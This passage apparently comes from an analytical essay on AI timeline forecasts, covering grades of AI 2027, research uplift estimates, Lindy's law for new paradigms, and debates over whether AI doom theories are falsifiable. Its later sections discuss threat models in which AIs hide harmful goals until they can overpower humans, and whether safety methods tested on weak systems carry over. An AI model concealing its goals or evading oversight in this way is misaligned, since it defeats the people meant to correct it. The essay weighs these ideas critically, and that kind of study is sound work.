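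A reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive. His forecast relied mainly on a year of time-horizon data, so the objection is weaker than it would be if he had relied on GPT-5 alone. In a later post, he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

In 2026 Greenblatt revised his forecast in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons seemed to be about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4, and he called this one of his key errors. The surprise was limited to work that suits AI unusually well. He thought the horizon on randomly selected tasks inside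 AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave critics more to check than most forecasts do, because it included dozens of dated details. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not) were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, but the title made it easy to mistake 2027 for the median.

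An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found reality about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Its author conceded that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The full grading came in February 2026 from two of the scenario's authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each measure they estimated a pace ratio, which amounts to

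pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. The actual pace was therefore between a third and a half of the predicted pace, and Lifland later put it at 44 percent.

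| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 or 84 percent. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, preferred the lower figures, even though they made its own record look worse, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which it considers less informative than capability.

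The authors' case was weaker on the time horizon. They found that it had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade.

The scenario's explosive phase runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the pace ratio of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

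In July 2026 they added a note raising the pace to about 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a fuller analysis published in August, put it between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and kept 75 percent as the working figure. Progress may not have sped up as much as the rise suggests, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also admitted that the scenario had clearly missed in predicting that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026, since they saw no sign of that.

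This grading method is weak because someone can work out a pace ratio for almost any outcome, even one in which the scenario is wrong about what happens, not just when. The forecasters say they also check whether events are heading in a different direction, but they set no ratio at which they would abandon the scenario. A commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts wrote that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards. Good grades for the first story don't imply that the second will come true.

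### The dispute over research speed-up

The second story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters call uplift. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast as it would without AI. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that by the forecasters' own estimate it was only 17 percent of what they had predicted.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was low mostly because, when they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025. They said uplift had since risen at about the rate they expected, but from a lower level.

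Revising the starting estimate can greatly change how much of the predicted gain seems to have occurred. In an invented example, forecasters estimate that uplift is 1.20 and predict that it will reach 1.50 in a year. It reaches 1.25, and they later revise their starting estimate to 1.00. Uplift has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30 (17 percent) when measured from the original estimate, but 0.25 (83 percent) when measured from the revised one.

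The newsletter's author accepted the explanation and corrected the post. Still, the forecasters were right to grade themselves against what they had originally written. They had misjudged the present, which is harder to excuse than misjudging the future. The mistake also affects their forecast, because research that starts with less help from AI takes longer to automate. Lifland conceded that nobody can observe uplift directly, so even the current figure is an educated guess.

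### From later dates to earlier ones

The authors' forecasts moved later over the course of 2025, then earlier in each of three further revisions in 2026. The forecasts use two milestones. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone for research than have the best human researchers without any AI.

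| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change under a subtitle about the group's earlier promise to update in both directions. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. At the time, the group's model used METR's time horizons, which had just risen sharply.

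The jump had already surprised Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR. In January she had forecast a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by early March. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra nevertheless judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, with ten months of the year left.

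In August the AI Futures authors added a method that relies on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so that

months until an automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is uplift today, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5 months. The logarithm comes to about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of spring 2028.

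The result depends heavily on today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit of 1.04, taken from a METR study, would push it back to the spring of 2030. He grew more confident because methods using time horizons and revenue gave nearly the same answer as this one. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three methods, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

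They also said that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable assumption for people who are campaigning for a slowdown and hope to change the date. But it makes a missed date harder to judge, because they could blame the miss on intervention by a company or government.

The November revision was much larger. From August to October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team reviewed internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

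Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February had apparently overtaken it by November. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. They said that the model had been wrong and that they could not yet tell which part had caused the error.

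METR's evidence was weak support for so large a change. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

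The 80 percent share is also open to dispute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, growing compute was still driving progress in 2026, through experiments as well as larger training runs.

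Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions were in the right direction but late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He says many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. He also worries that some people were overreacting. Both criticisms could be right, since forecasters who wait too long for confirmation are likely to overreact when it comes.

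The November forecast is at least easy to check. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down much, the forecasters will have been wrong about what they considered likely.

### A larger sample of forecasts

A handful of well-known forecasters may not be typical of people who worry about AI. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, gives a wider view. Around the end of 2024, soon after the first reports of a slowdown, the site began asking people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10 percent.

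Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
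| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Before some respondents answered, OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had already scored about 72 percent on SWE-bench and 24 percent on FrontierMath, so those two forecasts were less bold than they look. Even so, the respondents did not exaggerate what AI would do in a year of supposed slowdown. Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks, too low on hacking and far too low on revenue, and they most clearly overestimated how much the public would worry.

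Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them later, so the results could not show which group was right about the longer run. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks measure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, partly because of his view of how much benchmarks measure.

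A broader comparison in October 2026 reached a similar conclusion about speed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well.

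### Later dates and the same demands

In late 2025, when forecasters were still pushing their dates back, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that December. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the version in his newsletter, *Obsolete*, reports that most of them said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The interviewees still generally wanted stronger regulation.

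Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", which is true of the claim that AI is dangerous. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would matter enormously if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Evidence could overturn her position, but it would take far more than a single year of weak models.

Whether an unchanged demand is evasive depends on what is being demanded. When Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation before 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, a safety measure that helps only if automation arrives by then lost 40 percent of its expected value. His probability of arrival before 2033 fell only from 50 to 45 percent, so a measure that helps with any arrival before that year lost 10 percent. Someone who had supported a long research programme or a law on reporting accidents would therefore have had little reason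 to stop, but anyone who had called for emergency measures because AGI might be two years away should have become noticeably less insistent.

The AI Futures authors accept this link between dates and urgency when the news suggests greater danger. They wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman researcher in 2027 would make it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development, although they had already published proposals for slowing it that August. By the same reasoning, the later dates forecast in 2025 made a pause less urgent, and a campaigner who pressed for one just as hard throughout that year would have deserved the critics' suspicion.

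Most of the measures Lovely's interviewees wanted depended less on dates. Laws and international agreements take years to negotiate, so people who expect to need them in the 2030s have good reason to start early. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than superintelligence in 2027 would allow, or if it only works when superintelligence arrives that soon.

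## The reply that a new method will restart progress

People who expect AGI soon also reply to a slowdown that if the present method stops improving, researchers will find another and progress will continue. Critics distrust this reply most, because they think it could be repeated after every disappointment. In May 2026 Scott Alexander put numbers on it, which makes it easier to ask what would prove it wrong.

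In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) responds to people who think that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can never become AGI. They believe AGI needs a new paradigm, or basic change of method, and conclude that it is too far away to worry about. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, and disputes only that this makes AGI remote.

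### Nine years, sixteen years and a few months

He starts by listing landmark discoveries: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024.

Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI will be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may use it without being LLMs. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. So the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer, or as big as deep learning.

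He estimates how long such an advance would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something with an unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old and deep learning was sixteen, so the next advance as big as the transformer should take about nine more years, and the next as big as deep learning about sixteen. He puts the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years at 25 percent, and gives the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five. Many people who think LLMs will be enough to reach AGI expect it on about the same timescale.

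He briefly answers two objections. The first is that good ideas may get harder to find. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. The chip industry's record with Moore's law fits this pattern, though the pattern would end if hiring stopped. The second objection is that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers to scale up a new method quickly.

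He also claims that leading companies won't risk pursuing anything else while extra compute keeps improving LLMs. If scaling stalls, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have. Scaling will then resume from where it stopped.

### Where the numbers come from

All of Alexander's dates follow from one formula. If the last comparable advance happened a years ago, then

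P(no new advance within t years) = a/(a + t)

The formula looks arbitrary, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how it can arise. Suppose that breakthroughs come at a constant yearly rate k, which nobody knows, and that at the start every rate between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. For a known k, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives roughly 1/(Kt) once t is large. To get the chance of another t quiet years after a quiet years, divide the value at a + t by the value at a:

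[1/(K(a + t))] / [1/(Ka)] = a/(a + t)

The unknown maximum cancels out. Each year without a new method makes high rates of discovery less plausible, so the expected wait gets longer even though the research has not changed.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives t = a, a median wait of nine years for the transformer and sixteen for deep learning. Setting it to three-quarters, which leaves a 25 percent chance of an advance, gives t = a/3, or three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning, matching Alexander's figures. His earlier post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applied the same rule to the current trend in AI progress. It dated the trend to 2019 and gave it a 22 percent chance of ending within two years (1 − 7/9).

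He describes the law there as a claim about how long things last "on average", but his figures fit only the median. The mean wait under this formula is infinite because very long waits are too likely. As Ord points out, the median and the mean can't both equal the age. If the mean equaled the age, the chance of another transformer-sized advance would reach 25 percent in about seventeen months instead of three years.

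The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an equivalent rule. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and given it a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. The physicist Carlton Caves attacked the rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) by applying it to an imagined stranger at her fiftieth birthday party. She would have a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because it uses only her age and ignores the great deal we know about human lifespans.

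Alexander agrees that Lindy's law is a default for people who know almost nothing about the process. He thinks the next advance in AI will probably come sooner than the law predicts, mainly because the number of researchers is growing. A sceptic who thinks the remaining problems are unusually hard could adjust the estimate the other way, and Lindy's law gives no way to tell which of them is right.

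### What would count against it

The formula assigns a probability of one half to nobody finding anything to rival the transformer by 2035. It assigns one third to 18 years without such an advance, and one quarter to 27 years. Someone who rejects a forecast only when the outcome had less than a 5 percent chance would have to wait 171 years, until 2197.

Comparing Alexander's forecast with a rival one doesn't help much. A sceptic might give a breakthrough a 1 percent chance each year. Nine years without one would be 91 percent likely on that view and 50 percent likely on Alexander's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in the sceptic's favour. After eighteen years without one, the ratio would be 2.5.

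The law's forecast also changes every year, and *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the problem of how to judge a predictor that keeps updating. One way is to apply it to many things at once. If someone picks a hundred technologies at a random moment, about half should disappear before their age doubles, and about a quarter before it grows by a third. Ord reports that Gott had considerable success predicting how long Broadway plays would run. This is weak evidence about breakthroughs in AI, but it shows that the law can be tested on a large group, even though a single case can hardly refute it.

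Used consistently, the law makes forecasts less optimistic the longer no new paradigm appears. Nine more years without one would double the median wait from nine years to eighteen, and the wait for a 25 percent chance of one from three years to six. Anyone who then still expected the next paradigm in nine years would have stopped using the law. The law therefore obeys the rule that good and bad news must move a forecast in opposite directions.

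The prediction of a "few months of confusion" is much easier to refute. Two years without improvement after a wall would refute it, provided that people had agreed beforehand how to recognise the wall and the recovery. Without that agreement, a defender could say that the old method had never really stopped working, or that the confusion was still going on.

This claim also fits badly with the rest of the argument. With a = 9 years, the formula gives a transformer-sized advance only about a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given six-month period from now. Alexander's two posts together allow for a much longer stall. If the current trend has a 22 percent chance of ending by May 2028, and the chance of no transformer-sized advance by May 2031 is 64 percent, the chance of both is about one in seven, assuming the two are independent. In that case the stall would last at least three years unless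 a smaller advance was enough to end it.

### Which breakthroughs count

Everything so far depends on a, and a depends on which past advance the missing one resembles. Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about this. One called the transformer a clever refinement of earlier networks, and another called it a major new paradigm. A third thought Alexander should have listed backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network, which became widely known in 1986. A fourth argued that the brain's efficiency may come from being analogue, and that copying this would be a bigger change than the arrival of digital computing about 80 years earlier.

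| Advance that the next one must match | Age in 2026 (also the median wait) | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 | 0.7 | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 | 36% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 | 24% |
| Backpropagation | 40 | 13.3 | 11% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 19.7 | 8% |
| Digital computing | 80 | 26.7 | 6% |

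So the same law can support a 71 percent chance or a 6 percent chance, depending on how deep the flaw in LLMs goes. Forecasters have to decide that before they use the law, and the two sides disagree about it.

The law would also have given poor predictions at some points in the past. A reader pointed out that someone using Alexander's list in 2007 would have expected to wait another 40 years for a breakthrough, but deep learning arrived in three. The formula gives a 7 percent chance of a wait that short. In 2011 the same person would have expected the next advance within about a year, but the transformer took six, and the formula gives a 14 percent chance of a wait that long. The reader picked those dates because the law does badly on them, so the two misses prove little. But Alexander's list is too short to provide many fairer tests. One reply was that recent breakthroughs should count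 for more because the pace of research may have changed. That is sensible, but it adds another judgement that can change the estimate.

A further assumption is that one advance would be enough. Under Ord's model of a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least n advances within t years is [t/(a + t)]^n. If a is nine years, the chance of one transformer-sized advance within three years is 25 percent, of two about 6 percent, and of three under 2 percent. The median wait for two is almost 22 years. Someone who thinks AGI lacks several separate things, such as the ability to learn on the job and a better grasp of the physical world, can therefore fully accept Lindy's law and still expect AGI to take decades.

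### Is a replacement lying around?

Lindy's law alone is not enough to defend Alexander's "few months". Companies must also have good ideas in reserve that they are neglecting only because LLMs are still worth pursuing. One reader asked why smaller companies hadn't already used those ideas. They can't afford to compete on scale, so scaling has in effect already ended for them, and they have every reason to try something else. Another reader noted that LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had each raised more than a billion dollars for start-ups that look beyond LLMs. If those companies succeed, a new method may arrive before scaling stops working. If they keep failing, it will be harder to believe that a replacement is ready.

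New methods haven't always arrived quickly in the past either. Alexander's own list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. He could answer that computers were too slow for most of that time, and that the right idea appears once the hardware is ready. But one reader argued that researchers had enough compute to adopt backpropagation at least a decade earlier than they did.

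*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also contains an example that weakens this reply. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each replacing the last as it reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no country wanted to pay for the next generation. AI companies have far stronger reasons to continue, but a long stall might drive away the investors who fund the search for a new method.

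Even a good idea might take longer to use than Alexander expects. One reader doubted that scaling accounted for most of the years between the transformer and ChatGPT, since OpenAI also had to run many experiments, often one after another. Today's chips also suit the arithmetic that transformers need, and a different method might run badly on them. If development took two years, the date by which his argument gives AGI a 25 percent chance would move from 2029 to 2031. That is still not far off, so this objection weakens his "few months" estimate much more than his main conclusion.

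### The case of reasoning models

The last entry on Alexander's list is the best evidence for his view. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months before the reports that pretraining was disappointing, and capability kept rising quickly.

How much this proves depends on how surprising it was. The previous advance on the list was two years old in 2024, so by Lindy's law there was a 20 percent chance of another in any given half-year. If companies do keep replacements ready, the chance of one arriving on time might be 80 percent, though that figure is a guess. The likelihood ratio would then be four to one in Alexander's favour, which is respectable support from a single case.

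But reasoning models are a small step compared with what the sceptics say is missing. They are LLMs with extra training, and much of their early benefit came from one-time savings in post-training. Alexander also measures the wait for the next big advance from 2017, so he doesn't treat reasoning models as equal to the transformer. The success of reasoning models shows that companies can find a timely improvement within the existing paradigm, but it is much weaker evidence that they could quickly replace that paradigm.

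OpenAI was developing the method at least ten months before releasing it. Reuters reported on an early version of the project, then called Q*, in November 2023. This supports the idea that companies have promising methods in reserve. But it counts against the claim that they won't pursue them until scaling fails, because OpenAI was working on this one while many people there still expected a lot from bigger models.

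Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had predicted something like it in writing. By Lakatos's rule they earn credit, because they named a new development and it happened. Someone who had predicted only that some improvement would come was also right, but almost any improvement would have made that prediction true. Alexander published his argument in 2026, so he can't count what happened in 2024 as a successful prediction, and the next stall will be the argument's first test.

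### A chart exchanged for a hope

That stall seemed close to some people by October 2025, when Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was also running out of easy gains. He estimated that developers had to use 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to match the improvement a model gets from thinking 100 times as long. In a comment on his essay, a reader suggested that companies might find much more efficient methods, or might already have found them in secret.

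A sceptical commenter objected that this changed the argument. The original case for rapid progress rested on a measurable cause, the growth of compute and data. Once that cause weakens, the commenter wrote, anyone who still predicts rapid progress has to assume that a new cause will appear. Nobody can say whether the necessary idea will take 2 years, 20 or 200. Counting researchers, papers or dollars doesn't help, because nobody knows how many of them it takes to produce an idea. The commenter also imagined a case in which LLMs had made no progress for seven years. Someone could still have had a brilliant idea, but few people would have expected AGI soon for that reason.

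This is the best objection to the reply, and Lindy's law doesn't resolve it. The formula gives a probability even when we don't know what causes progress, but it doesn't identify a cause. If LLMs stall, their past improvement will be little help in predicting when a different method will arrive, although it has attracted money, chips and researchers that might help to find one. The commenter doubted even that these would help, since most of the money seemed to be going into products and data centres.

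But the objection doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far away. If the wait could be 2, 20 or 200 years, there is no basis for assuming it will be long. Alexander's formula implies much the same uncertainty. For an advance as big as the transformer, it gives an 18 percent chance within 2 years, 69 percent within 20 and 96 percent within 200.

Unlike Alexander, the reader who had hoped for better methods set a deadline. The reader said the sceptics would be right if systems trained with reinforcement learning showed no substantial gains within 18 to 24 months despite continued investment. That period ends in 2027, but the gains were already large by December 2026, so the sceptics have lost on the reader's terms. GPT-6 Astra's bigger pretraining run may explain some of the gains, however.

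## Whether the danger claim can be tested before the danger arrives

Stuart Russell pointed out that the danger claim, the fifth link of the compute chain, does not depend on AGI being imminent, so compute trends and AGI forecasts can't test it. Andreessen's question of what could happen before any catastrophe to show that the claim is wrong therefore remains open.

In 2024, after MIRI set out its plans for public campaigning, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, complained that its researchers rarely made novel predictions about anything that would happen before doom. As he understood it, several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless the world paused AI. His own figure was below 20 percent. He argued that if they understood AI well enough to be so confident of doom, they should be able to predict other things that would help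 outsiders judge their theory.

Another critic on LessWrong, who put MIRI's estimate of the risk above 99 percent, wanted predictions as precise as that number. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand. It would be a strange coincidence if someone could predict the impact and nothing else, so we should be suspicious of anyone who claims to.

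According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Other commenters gave examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a quintillion. Similarly, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves.

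These examples show that such predictions are possible, but people trust them because physicists have watched many atoms decay and Stockfish has won many games. Barnett added that the chess comparison assumes a lot about AI, including that it will be playing against humanity, that it will want to win and that winning means killing everyone. Many long-range forecasts also include predictions that can be checked sooner. For example, a climate model that gives a temperature for 2100 also gives one for 2040.

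### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, replied to both critics that an observation can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. Pessimists risked being proved wrong when they disagreed with people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, or who expected AI to remain a passive tool. They run no such risk against an optimist who expects the same powerful agents but a good outcome. In that case, he argued, the optimist's theory is equally untestable, so it is unfair to criticize only the pessimists for this.

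He was also frustrated by how the argument had shifted. He said that when MIRI claimed AGI was coming and would kill everyone, most people denied both parts. As evidence for the first part accumulated, most people accepted it and began to call the second unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves some credit for the first part, but that credit doesn't extend to the second. The LessWrong critic thought the futurist and famous AI optimist Ray Kurzweil deserved at least as much credit for the broad early predictions.

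Martin Randall, another commenter, denied that falsifiability is symmetric, because looking at the sky can refute a theory that implies it is green but not one that allows it to be any colour. Kokotajlo answered that single observations rarely refute theories, which mostly gain or lose probability in small steps.

Both men have a point. The invented numbers below show how likely each of four theories makes three possible records of AI behaviour before superintelligence:

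| Theory | Serious misbehaviour keeps growing | Occasional misbehaviour, which developers fix | No serious misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open danger: AIs have harmful goals and show them early | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Late rescue: AIs cause trouble early, but people gain control just in time | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hidden danger: AIs have harmful goals and may conceal them until they can win | 20% | 40% | 40% |
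| Training works: AIs want roughly what developers intend | 0% | 50% | 50% |

"Open danger" and "late rescue" make the same predictions about everything before superintelligence, so no evidence from that period can favour either, although only one ends in catastrophe. Kokotajlo had this case in mind. Randall's objection applies to the other pair, "training works" and "hidden danger". "Training works" rules out one of the three outcomes and could be refuted next year, while "hidden danger" is compatible with all of them.

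But a theory that allows every outcome has to divide its probability among them. If no serious misbehaviour appears, that evidence favours "training works" over "hidden danger" by 50 to 40. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give "hidden danger" a 44 percent probability, so the absence of serious misbehaviour counts slightly against it. Its defenders could stop even this from counting against it by changing its probabilities after every observation, so that it always seemed to have predicted what happened.

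Kokotajlo thought falsifiability was more useful for judging people than theories, since fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predicting anything their listeners don't already expect. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

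### The theory that Mechanize attacks

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), say they think Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do adjust their theory afterwards. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The essay criticizes a theory about what AIs will want and doesn't address compute trends, so a slowdown in pretraining would neither help nor hurt its argument.

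The theory appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", which has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*. Training rewards an AI for behaving well, but many motives could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for having descendants and produced people who love ice cream. They expect AIs to acquire similarly strange drives, which would mostly produce helpful behaviour until the AIs became powerful. The book also tells a story of human extinction, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the story "isn't a prediction".

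Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about the AI systems that would precede a hostile superintelligence. Without such predictions, they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor expected such capable AI to be so easy to make friendly, yet claimed afterwards that their theory had always been compatible with both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without specific evidence.

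Reviewers had similar doubts. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the book for supporting an extraordinary claim with thought experiments. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) says the case depends on questions that nobody has resolved.

One passage in the Mechanize essay undermines its main charge, that the theory is unfalsifiable. The passage says that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. A more consistent complaint would be that the theory does make a prediction, but its defenders protect it with the auxiliary assumption that an AI too weak to win will behave itself.

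S.K. makes roughly that assumption in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply. S.K. argues that no existing model would gain anything by destroying people, because none could survive without them. This may well be true, but by Lakatos's standard it improves the theory only if it leads to a new prediction that succeeds, and S.K. doesn't say how capable a model would have to be before its good behaviour became reassuring.

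The two sides also disagree about whether a useful test is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can try out their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. They give the example of Microsoft, which is hard to control in some ways but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can find and correct problems. If they are right, that stage will provide evidence about the danger claim, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a method could pass every test at that stage and still fail on an AI capable of killing everyone.

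### What each side had predicted

In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they say look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

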